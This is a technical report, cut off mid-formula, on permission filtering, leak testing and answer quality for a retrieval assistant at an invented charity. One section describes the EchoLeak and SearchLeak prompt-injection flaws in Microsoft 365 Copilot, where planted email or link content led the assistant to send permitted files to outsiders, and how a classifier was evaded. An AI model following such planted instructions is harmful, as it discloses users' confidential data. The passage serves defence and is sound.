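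The division is less clear when the software must interpret a question before it knows which permission to check. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) discusses assistants that query databases of customers or accounts. Suppose an adviser asks about "Sarah's arrears" and the assistant replies, "Do you mean Sarah Ahmed or Sarah Lewis?" If Sarah Lewis is another team's client, the assistant has revealed that she is known to the charity and possibly that she is in arrears. The paper therefore requires the permission check to narrow the candidates before the assistant shows them.

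### Copies that escape the filter

A search filter restricts only what people retrieve through the search. Once a passage has been used in an answer, its contents can remain in places that have no access-control list.

To save time and money, the charity might cache each answer and reuse it when someone repeats the question. If the software matches answers by question alone, a senior caseworker's answer about a restricted file can go to an adviser who asks the same question but isn't allowed to see that file. The software needs to record which documents each answer used and check that the new asker has permission to see all of them before reusing the answer.

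The same rule works for summaries. If $\operatorname{aud}(d)$ is the set of people who may read document $d$, then a summary $m$ of documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$ should have the audience

$$\operatorname{aud}(m)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{aud}(d_i)$$

By default, a weekly summary that draws on three teams' files is open only to people who are allowed to read all three sets. This default is safe but stricter than many managers would like, and somebody may decide to release a summary more widely once a person has checked it.

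Some assistants also remember earlier conversations. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) gives each stored item an audience, based on who was present when the assistant recorded it. In the paper's example, if the assistant learns something in a group conversation with Alice, Bob and its owner, it can use that later with Bob. If Alice tells it something privately, it can't use that with Bob or in the group. If the assistant can't establish who is present, it uses only public items. The paper cites an earlier test of a similar rule that found no forbidden items in 79 invented scenarios.

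The same reasoning applies to where an answer appears. As the Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* points out, an assistant may check access when it retrieves information but not when it posts the result. If the adviser asks about a client in a channel that forty colleagues can read, the assistant should not rely on her permissions alone. It should either use only documents that everyone in the channel may read or send her the answer privately.

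Deleted passages can persist too, because some vector databases mark a vector as deleted but leave it in the index until someone rebuilds it. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Chakraborttii and colleagues, who reconstructed text from these leftover vectors. The reconstructed text scored 0.207 for overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell to zero when the system changed its encryption keys. On clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 even without that defence, because the reconstruction tool handled medical language poorly. An ordinary adviser cannot reach these vectors through the search box, but someone who obtains the database or a backup could, so a promise to erase a client's file should include rebuilding the index.

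### The delay after someone loses access

Copied permissions go out of date. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) treats the validity of permissions over time as a separate problem from prompt injection, and one that traditional access-control models only partly cover.

The delay that matters to the charity is the time between a change in SharePoint and the matching update to its own index, which depends on how often the copying program runs. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its vector, and zero when one database transaction did both, but they were timing two writes in a test system, which doesn't include the wait for the copying program.

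Suppose a charity copies file permissions to its assistant at two each night. At nine one morning, a manager learns that an adviser is friends with the violent man a client fled, and removes the adviser from the folder that holds her case. The assistant will keep giving the adviser passages from her file for 17 hours, and possibly longer. According to Microsoft, routine indexing runs in the current preview pick up changes to a SharePoint file that has its own permissions, but changes that a file inherits from a folder or site need an explicit refresh. Because the manager changed the folder's permissions, the two o'clock run could leave the adviser's access in place.

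A live check on the final passages would stop this at once. Without one, the charity needs a way to withdraw access urgently, such as a short list of blocked users and documents that the software checks before every prompt. Someone should then refresh the index. The manager also has to deal with what the assistant has already given the adviser. Arceo and Narsing warn that long conversations can carry earlier material forward without a new permission check. If the adviser opened the file on Monday and returns to the same conversation on Wednesday, her address may still be in the text that the software sends to the model. The software must check his access to the conversation's sources at every turn, or delete the conversation when he loses access.

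## Testing the permission boundary and finding what it does not stop

Even when a permission filter works as intended, forbidden text can reach an adviser through a cached answer or an old conversation. The charity therefore has to test the whole assistant, from the question to the answer on the screen, and state precisely what it is testing for.

### What should stay the same

Changing a document that a user may not read should not change what the assistant tells her. To put this formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the collection that match in every document in $R(u)$ and may differ anywhere else. If $A(u,q,D)$ is the answer that user $u$ gets to question $q$, then

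$$D|_{R(u)}=D'|_{R(u)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A(u,q,D)\sim A(u,q,D')$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the two answers have the same probability distribution. The answers themselves can differ, because a model may word its answer differently each time even when nothing has changed.

Computer scientists call this property non-interference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described it in 1982 for a machine that handles both secret ("high") and ordinary ("low") information. The machine has the property if the same low inputs always produce the same low outputs, whatever the high inputs are. For the charity, the low inputs are the adviser's question and the 2,000 documents she may read, and the high inputs are the other 38,000. All the charity's figures are invented.

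Non-interference requires more than keeping forbidden text out of the answer. Suppose the adviser asks about a tenant on another team's list and the assistant replies, "I can't discuss that case." The reply quotes nothing, but it reveals that a case exists. If someone deleted the file, the assistant would say it had found nothing, so its answer depends on a document the adviser may not read.

Post-filtering also breaks the property, though less seriously, because deleting the forbidden case files that crowd the hardship fund note out of the results would improve the adviser's answer. Approximate and keyword searches can have similar effects, because their results depend partly on the whole collection. An adviser could learn very little from such a change, and the charity might accept it. But the tests will detect it, so the team should decide in advance which differences count as leaks.

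### Three tests

The simplest test is a grid of users against documents. For each cell, a tester signs in as the user, asks a question that the document answers better than any other, and checks the log to see whether any of the document's passages reached the prompt. With 50 users, the charity's grid would have two million cells. The team can shrink it by treating documents with the same access-control list as one kind of document, and users with the same group memberships as one kind of user. Eight kinds of user and 40 kinds of document would need only 320 cells. The users should include unusual cases, such as someone who left a team yesterday and an account that belongs to no group.

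The expected result for each cell should come from the source's owner. If the tester takes it from the access-control list, any oversharing already in the list will pass the test. The tester should also check the cells where access is allowed, since an assistant that never retrieves anything would pass a test of only the denied cells.

In a second test, the team plants decoys, or invented documents, in restricted folders. Each contains a fact that appears nowhere else, such as a grant of £4,317 to a tenant at "Heronsgate Wharf". If that fact turns up in an answer to someone without permission to read the folder, the team knows there is a leak and where it started. Software can also search caches, summaries and logs for the fact all year round.

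The tester should first ask the question as a user who is allowed to read the decoy, because a decoy that nobody can retrieve cannot show whether the permissions work. Liu and colleagues similarly say that researchers should count a low leakage score only if the attack works on an unprotected system. Decoys can also miss leaks, because a model might paraphrase the text as "a grant of just over £4,000 near the river". Liu and colleagues review related methods that plant marks in a collection to detect copying by others. The integrity of one such mark fell from 100% to 46.67% after outside material was added to the database.

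Paired runs test non-interference directly. The team makes two copies of a test index, changes one forbidden document in one of them, and runs the same question against both as the same user. For example, a case file might record a grant of £600 in one index and £9,000 in the other. Deleting the file from one index shows whether its existence alone affects the answer.

### Allowing for random variation in paired runs

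The two answers will often differ even when nothing has leaked. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and turning off this randomness doesn't make them fully repeatable. Liu and colleagues ran four models that always took the most likely next word, and varied only the order of the questions and how many the computer processed together. Between 6.2% and 18.8% of the items changed, depending on the model.

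The team can avoid most of this problem by comparing the prompts instead of the answers. If the prompts are identical, and nothing else the model receives depends on the documents, the forbidden document can't have affected the answer, and any difference between the answers comes from the model's own variation. This check needs no statistics and takes little enough compute to run on thousands of pairs.

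Comparing prompts doesn't cover every route. A cache can return an old answer without building a prompt, and a model trained on the charity's files may have absorbed their contents. To test these routes, the team has to compare answers and ask each question many times. It should alternate between the two versions so that an update to the model halfway through doesn't look like a leak.

Suppose the tester asks a question 20 times with the forbidden file in place and 20 times without it. Five answers mention an earlier grant, and all five come from the runs with the file. If the file made no difference, the chance of all five falling in that set would be

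$$\binom{20}{5}\Big/\binom{40}{5}\approx0.024$$

That is good reason to suspect a leak, but in a hundred such comparisons, a couple could look this suspicious by chance. The team should repeat any suspicious pair with fresh runs. Twenty runs can also easily miss a rare leak. If the file affected one answer in 50, 20 runs would show no effect about 67% of the time.

### How much a clean result proves

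Suppose that each test has a probability $p$ of exposing a leak and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx2.996$. After 1,000 clean queries, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30 leaks a month among the charity's 10,000 questions. A system that leaks on 0.2% of queries has a $0.998^{1000}\approx13.5\%$ chance of passing all 1,000 tests. To bring the upper bound down to one leak a month, the charity would need about 30,000 clean tests.

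The approximation $3/n$ is slightly too high when $n$ is small. Liu and colleagues found that none of 15 copyright-related studies used copying in the model's answers as its main measure, and they give an upper bound of 18.1%. The exact formula gives the same figure, while $3/n$ gives 20%.

Budigi and Sirigiri's comparison of database and application filtering seems weak by the same arithmetic, because it rests on only two leaks. If the two designs leaked equally often, both leaks would still occur with application filtering about a quarter of the time.

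The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but a thousand rewordings of one question about one file are much closer to one test than to a thousand. It covers only questions like those in the test, which may be nothing like the questions an attacker would ask. Of the 118 studies Liu and colleagues reviewed, 51 allowed an attacker only one query, and 11 let the attacker send several and adapt them to the replies.

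Yet there are good reasons to trust a well-designed filter more than the count alone would justify. The count treats the assistant as a black box that might leak at any moment. The charity knows more than that, because it can check three claims:

- Every passage passes through the filter on its way to the prompt.
- The filter drops every passage whose access-control list doesn't include the user or one of her groups.
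- The lists are right.

If all three claims hold, no question can bring a forbidden passage into the prompt, even one that nobody thought to test. A programmer can check the first two by reading the code and confirming that no other part of the system can query the index. For the third, software can compare all 40,000 lists in the index with the source system, and each source's owner can check that the source system is right. Testers then look for a case in which one of the claims fails.

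Comparing the lists also suits how permission filters fail. A folder with a broken list fails every time someone asks about it and never otherwise, so a thousand random questions might miss it, but comparing the lists would find it.

The third claim is the weakest. In Liu and colleagues' testbed, withholding unlabeled passages stopped the leaks caused by missing labels and slightly lowered answer quality. It doesn't stop leaks when a label is present but wrong. When 12.5% of the forbidden documents had wrong labels, the filter let through exactly those documents because it couldn't distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

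### When permitted documents reach an outsider

An assistant can pass all of these tests and still disclose confidential material, because the tests cover only documents the user may *not* read. Through prompt injection, someone who can't read the charity's files can plant an instruction where the assistant will read it, causing the assistant to retrieve files using the permissions of a user who can.

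EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines in a detailed case study. An attacker only had to email an employee who used Copilot in her normal work. Copilot could then send the attacker confidential material from her emails and files without her clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its type, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against a customer.

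A similar flaw, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026. This time the victim had to click a link, as The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to stop it. Clicking it could expose emails, calendar entries and any indexed files the victim had permission to open. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) adds that one-time login codes were at risk. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had no evidence of malicious use.

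Neither flaw required a mistake in anyone's permissions. Copilot retrieved documents that the employee was allowed to read, and those documents reached someone who wasn't. Permission scoping still limits the damage, since an attacker who hijacks the adviser's session at the charity can reach 2,000 documents rather than 40,000. The same attack on a director could expose nearly everything. Varonis, the company that found SearchLeak, therefore recommends tightening access so that Copilot indexes less.

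Some of the other defences make attacks harder but can't guarantee to stop them. A team can mark text from outsiders and instruct the model not to follow any commands in it, or use a classifier to look for planted instructions. Microsoft already had such a classifier, and EchoLeak got past it.

Fixed rules are more dependable, though each takes something away. One rule keeps outside emails out of the assistant's reach. Reddy and Gujral note that this restores a security boundary but may hide relevant information. That would be a serious loss for the charity, because its case files are full of letters from landlords and emails from clients. Another rule closes the routes by which information can leave. The charity's assistant could show its answers as plain text, load nothing from outside and be unable to send messages. Advisers would still want links to the sources, so ordinary software could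 add them from the passage identifiers instead of letting the model write them. This rule has to cover every route. Microsoft also restricted what Copilot's answers could contact, but both flaws allowed a way around the restrictions.

### When the facts escape without the documents

Some documents reveal confidential information only when combined. Suppose the charity keeps the address of a women's refuge in a locked folder. Every adviser may read the staff rota, which shows that an outreach worker visits the refuge on Tuesdays, and the mileage claims, which show where that worker drove on Tuesdays. An adviser who asks where the worker goes each week could get the address, even though the assistant retrieved nothing from the locked folder.

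Changing the locked document wouldn't change this answer, so the system satisfies non-interference. Access-control lists can't express the problem either, because they can permit someone to read the rota and the mileage claims but can't prohibit her from combining them. People could always make such connections by hand, but an assistant that retrieves both documents for one question saves them the work.

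Research offers little direct guidance on this. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) describe two related attacks. In data extraction, an attacker reconstructs sensitive data from a system's outputs. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record is in the collection, which would itself be harmful if the collection held the files of people fleeing violence. They also found that many papers discuss leakage but few state exactly which kind they protect against.

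Liu and colleagues' testbed used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. People wrote three questions about each document to test whether its facts had leaked. Some documents were open to the asker but not to be quoted, and others were off limits entirely. The main defence was a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. An automated attacker, which never saw the test questions, had three queries per document and could adapt each one to the earlier replies.

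The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-8B, on the 40 documents in the main comparison. Copying means the answers reproduced at least 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words), even in a disguised form that software could decode.

| Defence | Documents copied | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Guard | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| Guard, and an instruction to summarise | 0.0% | 39.2% |
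| Guard and access filter | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| Guard, access filter and instruction to summarise | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The guard blocked all copying, but the attacker still recovered nearly half of the hidden facts because a model can state a fact in other words. With one query, the attacker recovered only 3.3% of the facts, and with two, 5.0%, so a team that tried one question per document would have missed nearly all of the leakage.

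With 40 documents, these figures are rough. The 95% interval for the guard's 48.3% runs from 36.7% to 60.8%, so the test can't establish that the guard protected the facts. The recovery rate with the guard was higher for Wikipedia (62.7%) than for scientific papers (24.4%), perhaps partly because the model had learned some of the Wikipedia facts in training. The asker was still entitled to use some of the documents that the guard protected from quotation, so the 22.5% that remained with the access filter doesn't mean that the filter failed.

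For the charity, the most useful result is the drop from 48.3% to 22.5%. A model can't paraphrase a document it never receives. The guard would help if the charity had promised a publisher not to reproduce a licensed legal handbook, but it would do little to keep a client's history secret. Tests should look for facts as well as wording, and allow several follow-up questions.

The refuge's address is harder to protect. The charity could remove destinations from the mileage claims before indexing them, or restrict the claims to the finance team, but it first has to notice that the sources reveal the address when combined. The source owners may miss this because each of them reviews only one source. A tester could help by taking the charity's most sensitive facts one at a time and trying to work each one out from an ordinary adviser's account. Removing details can also make retrieval worse.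 Liu and colleagues cite a study in which replacing names and other identifying details lowered a retrieval score by up to 35%.

### When several people read the answer

Researchers at Microsoft would extend the rule for shared channels to every exchange: whatever goes into an answer must be open to everyone involved. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. The assistant should check both people's permissions before it gives the model anything. If $V$ is the set of people involved, the search covers only

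$$S(V)=\bigcap_{v\in V}R(v)$$

The set shrinks quickly. If two advisers from different teams both have access only to the charity's 600 guidance notes and policies, the assistant can draw on 600 documents instead of 2,000 when one writes to the other. A landlord has no access to the charity's files, so the assistant could use only public material in a letter to him. That would often make it useless for these letters, because a letter about a client's arrears has to mention them.

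Bhatt and colleagues therefore allow exceptions by consent. If Alice will see the draft before it goes out, the assistant can ask her permission to use material that Bob isn't allowed to read. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it must leave that material out. Showing Alice the finished draft isn't enough, because a planted instruction can lead the model to disclose information in a form she won't recognise. A consent request would protect her better if it named the documents Bob can't open before the model used them.

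Bhatt and colleagues apply the same rule to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on an organisation's own documents. No search filter can remove what a model has learned this way, so they would give the model only to people who may read *every* document used in its training. The organisation must therefore choose a set of users and a set of documents so that every user may read every document. Finding the largest such combination is computationally hard, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct access-control list, software collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of them. It keeps the combination with the most user-document pairs. If 60 advisers share 600 guidance notes and a team of six shares 2,000 case files, the software would keep the advisers' combination, because it has 36,000 pairs and the team's has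 12,000. The charity would end up with a model that every adviser could use but that had learned nothing from the case files.

The paper reports that Microsoft offers a version of this rule in Copilot Tuning, its fine-tuning product. It does not describe a deployment for retrieval, where the rule would run on every question and the loss of material would be most obvious. Bhatt and colleagues maintain that the rule provably protects confidentiality, whereas classifiers and output filters catch attacks only some of the time. The proof depends on accurate permissions, and they acknowledge that access-control lists can be wrong and can change.

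It also depends on who counts as a participant. In EchoLeak, the employee asked the question for herself, so a check on the answer's recipients would have found only her. To stop the leak, the rule would have to count the author of every retrieved email as a participant too. One message from outside would then limit the whole answer to documents that its sender could read. For the charity's advisers, one letter from a landlord among the retrieved passages would rule out using the rest of the client's file.

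## What restricting the sources does to the answers

Last year's eviction guidance at the charity tells advisers to refer a client to its law firm once the court has set a hearing date. In March the firm cut its hours, and a memo to managers changed the rule, so that advisers should now refer a client as soon as the landlord's notice arrives. The memo also discusses whether to replace the firm, so only managers may read it. (The charity, its policies and its figures are invented.)

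An adviser whose client has just received a notice asks the assistant when to make the referral. The search finds the guidance, and the assistant tells her to wait for a hearing date. The answer is grounded in a permitted source, but it is wrong, and the firm may have nobody free by the time the court sets a date.

The hardship fund's old deadline misled everyone because nobody had updated the note. Here the current rule is in the index, and a manager who asks the same question can get the right answer. Neither the manager nor the person who got the wrong answer has any reason to suspect a problem unless they happen to compare answers.

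### When a narrower search helps and when it harms

An organisation leaves a document off the approved list because of a problem with the document, such as being a draft, out of date, or one caseworker's opinion. Choosing the approved sources can therefore improve the answers. Permissions depend on the reader, so they remove good evidence as readily as bad and improve the answers only by chance.

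Restricting the sources sometimes improves an answer by luck. Suppose a manager can open three drafts of a new hardship policy, one of which proposes a deadline of 21 days. The assistant might quote that draft to her as if it were the rule, while an adviser who can't open the drafts gets an answer from the current note. Unrelated passages can also lead models to wrong answers, as they did in several studies reviewed in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

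Even an official website's pages may need filtering. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the developers filter the site's pages to favour authoritative and current ones. They also reviewed every document type on the site and gave each a weight, which helps current guidance rank higher in the results.

Permission checks need not make the remaining answers worse. The synthetic study in *Beyond Document Retrieval* tested two versions of a database assistant on 21 questions. One ran each query directly, and the other first checked permissions and confirmed which customer the question was about. Each version was right on 90% of the questions that both answered. The direct version also gave eight confidently wrong answers, while the checked version gave none. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, and the 90% figure excludes every question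 that the checked version declined.

The harm comes from evidence that the filter removes, on top of the permitted passages that a filtered search may miss. Let $E(q)$ be the set of documents that someone would need to answer question $q$ correctly. The assistant can use only

$$E(q)\cap S(u)$$

where $S(u)$ is the set that user $u$ may search. If this contains all of $E(q)$, the user loses nothing. If it is empty, the search returns little of use, and the model has a fair chance of noticing. The eviction question falls between these cases. One of the two necessary documents remains, and it reads like a complete answer.

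Suppose that 2% of the charity's 10,000 monthly questions concern a rule that a later memo has changed, and that the asker can't open the memo in a fifth of those cases. Then 40 people a month would receive the old rule, with nothing in the software's logs to mark the answers as unusual.

The charity can look for these cases before advisers run into them. A tester takes questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking, such as those about deadlines and referral rules, and asks the assistant each one from both an adviser's account and a manager's. When the answers differ, someone with access to both sets of sources finds out why. The cause might be a hidden memo or a draft that only managers can see.

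### How models behave when evidence is missing

Ideally, a model would answer when its passages contain enough information to answer the question and decline otherwise. Joren and colleagues defined *sufficient context* to find out whether wrong answers came from models that misused good passages or from passages that lacked the answer. A question $Q$ and its retrieved text $C$ have sufficient context if some plausible answer $A'$ to $Q$ follows from the information in $C$.

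The test is fairly strict about missing information. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. Text that is inconclusive or contradicts itself is insufficient.

But $A'$ doesn't have to be true. Joren and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because software that checks the passages before answering can't know the true answer. The eviction guidance is therefore sufficient context for the adviser's question, and a perfect sufficiency check would let the wrong answer through. The permission filter can even turn insufficient context into sufficient context. If the memo contradicted the guidance and it wasn't clear which was newer, a manager's passages would count as insufficient, but the adviser's would pass because the filter had removed the memo.

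The researchers had people label 115 difficult question-and-text pairs, then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched their labels 93% of the time. The researchers also recorded how models answered the labelled questions.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Declined, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
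|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Missing evidence made all four models more likely to give a wrong answer, though GPT-4o only slightly. All four still declined to answer more often than they answered wrongly. But on three larger public question sets, models without sufficient context tended to invent an answer more often than they declined, especially when a question required several facts from different places.

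Retrieval also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since the passages did answer some of the questions. Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of text also raises a model's confidence. If so, a search that returns a few permitted but inadequate passages could be more dangerous than one that returns nothing.

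A simple remedy would be to block every answer whose context is insufficient. This would also discard many good answers, because the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of such questions in the public sets, sometimes from what they had learned in training and sometimes by guessing between two options. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and declined the questions with the worst combined scores. Among the questions that the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. (The same signal can help to choose questions for a person.)

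Training a model to decline questions worked less well. The team fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 examples and replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that lacked sufficient context. On one question set, the model declined 2.2% of questions after training, down from 11.8%, and got 74.8% wrong, up from 59.4%.

These models date from 2024. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 later models on material closer to office work. They took 491 real questions from company logs in China, attached detailed instructions to each, and paired them with flawed search results to make 983 cases. In 227 of these, the passages were on the right subject but didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining to answer 42.7% of them. The worst model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, declined 6.6%.

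In another 309 cases, the passages contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the conflict most often, in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 least often, in 18.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it in 26.9%, so a model that is good at declining isn't necessarily good at spotting contradictions. The charity's managers can face this problem because their searches can return both the guidance and the memo. A manager is more likely than the adviser to get the right answer, because the right document is in the prompt, but the model may still overlook the conflict and repeat the old rule.

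All 13 models recognised more conflicts when the prompt told them how to handle contradictory sources, but instructions about missing information made a clear difference to refusals in only two. Miao and colleagues suggest that a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas recognising a gap requires the model to judge what is absent. They didn't assign the instructions at random, though, so the questions with instructions may have differed in other ways.

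The low refusal rates should worry anyone who relies on a model to notice missing evidence, but they don't predict how often a model would refuse at the charity. The questions were in Chinese, and the researchers constructed about 95% of the gaps and 91% of the conflicts themselves. None of the models is from 2026, and newer ones may decline to answer more reliably. Even a better model could not find the contradiction in the adviser's passages, because the filter has removed one side of it.

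### Whether approved sources make answers reliable

Restricting tools to trusted sources did not prevent invented answers in an early test, although suppliers often present it as a cure. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer from the companies' own databases. The tools gave false or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. The products have changed since, so the figures are useful mainly as early evidence.

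GOV.UK Chat is a more recent test, because it answers only from guidance on the British government's website. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the tool's accuracy score rose from 76%, the earliest benchmark, to 90% across all topics. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives a higher starting figure of 80% for the first user test in November 2023.

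The assistant already drew on GOV.UK when it scored 76%, so the restriction to official sources can't explain the whole improvement. The developers credit their own data science and better underlying models, and during the same period they changed how they split pages, ranked results, interpreted questions and instructed the model. Some of those changes led the assistant to select better pages within GOV.UK, but the published scores don't separate their effects.

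The developers set six criteria for judging each new version:

- *Groundedness*: answers strictly follow the retrieved GOV.UK content.
- *Relevance and answer rate*: answers address the question, and the assistant handles questions outside its scope properly.
- *Factual accuracy*: assessors can verify every fact against GOV.UK.
- *Factual completeness*: answers include all the necessary details.
- *Reliability*: performance and answers stay consistent.
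- *Reputational safety*: the assistant avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that would embarrass the government.

Subject experts and automated tools, including language models acting as judges, assess the answers. Tax specialists at HMRC scored them for an earlier trial (Government Digital Service, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published content, so the remaining 10% includes incomplete answers as well as false ones. The team says that an "inaccurate" answer often covers only part of the question, but it has published no breakdown.

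Both accuracy and groundedness are judged against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeated an outdated page could pass both, unless an expert happened to know the page was wrong. That is a small risk for a government whose website is the official statement of its guidance. At the charity, the same method would rate the adviser's eviction answer as accurate, because every fact in it matches the approved note.

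The 90% also needs reading beside the answer rate. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the accuracy score covers only the questions it answered, then

$$0.88\times0.90\approx0.79$$

so about 79% of in-scope questions receive an accurate answer, 9% receive an inaccurate one and 12% receive none. The developers raised the answer rate partly by having the assistant ask what a user meant when a question was ambiguous.

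Outside testers found errors that would be expensive to act on. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the assistant common tax questions in May and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The assistant correctly explained whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But it told a user who planned to give a house to a sister that no capital gains tax would be due, without mentioning that the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. When someone with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying a heating payment, it began with a firm "No" and only later suggested checking total income, which determines whether the payment must be repaid. LITRG thought the assistant's accuracy on tax was below 90% but acknowledged that its sample was small.

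LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle asked the assistant about eligibility for tax-free childcare after a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000. The assistant replied that the scheme has no upper income limit, which missed the £100,000 threshold. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes a mostly sound answer about rental income that omitted the choice between deducting a £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. These examples show that a model restricted to official pages can misstate or omit a rule that decides the case. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the testers picked hard questions and published the striking results.

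Approved sources may still be better than none. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. Separate research from the Open Data Institute found that general chatbots were mostly accurate on such questions but sometimes significantly wrong. The chatbots became less accurate when researchers made them answer more briefly. GOV.UK Chat also links to the approved page it used, so users can check the answer.

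However, the official label can discourage people from checking. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes users who believed that answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK, or that they would spot any mistake themselves. The team added explanations of how the technology fails, and new users of the app now see a message encouraging them to double-check answers. The warning leaves much of the risk with the user. Which? points out that taxpayers must still pay what they owe if the assistant misleads them, and that they are unlikely to be able to overturn a penalty by blaming the assistant, because it repeatedly advises them to check.

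A charity that chooses an assistant only by its measured faithfulness to the sources may pick the less useful one. Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, compared two models on technical support cases at Dell. On longer questions, Llama 3.3 scored higher than gpt-oss on a standard measure of faithfulness, by 0.81 to 0.60. When a judging model also considered the customer's case history and what had already failed, gpt-oss scored higher on whether its steps would resolve the problem, by 0.82 to 0.68. The judge also rated gpt-oss slightly higher on grounding, so part of the disagreement is about how to measure faithfulness.

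### Four responses to partly forbidden evidence

*Beyond Document Retrieval* lists three possible responses to a question that needs both permitted and forbidden material. The assistant can refuse, answer from the permitted part and explain the limit, or ask for a narrower question. It can also hand the question to a person with wider access.

| Response | Where it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
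| Refuse | A partial answer could cause serious harm | Answers that the permitted documents could have supported |
| Answer from the permitted part and say so | The permitted part is useful by itself | Wrong answers, when the missing part would have changed the rest |
| Ask for a narrower question | The request covers separate areas, and the asker may see one of them | The asker's time, and nothing gained if a single rule is at stake |
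| Hand over | A reviewer may read the missing document | The reviewer's time and a delay |

Suppose an adviser in the North team, who is allowed to see only that team's files, asks how many clients in the North and South teams face eviction. The assistant can give her the North figure and say that it covers only her team, or ask whether that figure would be enough. Either is better than refusing, because the North count is correct whatever the South files contain.

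The eviction guidance is harder to divide. Any narrower version of "When do I refer this client?" still depends on the memo, and the permitted half of the evidence gives the wrong instruction. Adding "Based on the guidance available to you" before "wait for a hearing date" makes the answer more honest, but the client still misses her chance of a solicitor.

Even a refusal that follows the rules can leave the user with no next step. When a tester from Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax, it refused repeatedly, even after she reworded the question as it had suggested. It isn't supposed to give advice, so the refusals may have followed its rules. Where GOV.UK has no complete answer, the assistant may instead give a partial one and point to the closest guidance. The government also hopes eventually to connect users to departmental staff within the same conversation.

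GOV.UK Chat can report that no page covers a subject without revealing anything private, because anyone could find that out by looking. The charity's assistant, by contrast, may not answer a question because only managers can read about the subject.

The assistant would also have difficulty detecting when a missing document would change the answer. Thousands of case files that the adviser can't open resemble any question about tenancies. If the assistant refused or added a warning whenever a forbidden document looked relevant, it would do so for most of her questions. To pick out the few documents that matter, it would have to write one answer with the forbidden text and one without it, then compare them. That would put the restricted memo into a prompt for someone who isn't allowed to read it, which permission scoping is meant to prevent.

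### Warnings that reveal what they conceal

A warning about restricted documents can reveal that they exist, just as the reply "I can't discuss that case" can reveal that there is a case. If an adviser asks about job losses and the assistant warns of restricted documents for the North team but not for the South, the adviser can guess that the North team has a redundancy plan.

Occasional false warnings would blur the signal. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that a restricted plan exists. The assistant always warns when there is one and warns with probability $f$ when there isn't. After seeing a warning, she should believe that the plan exists with probability

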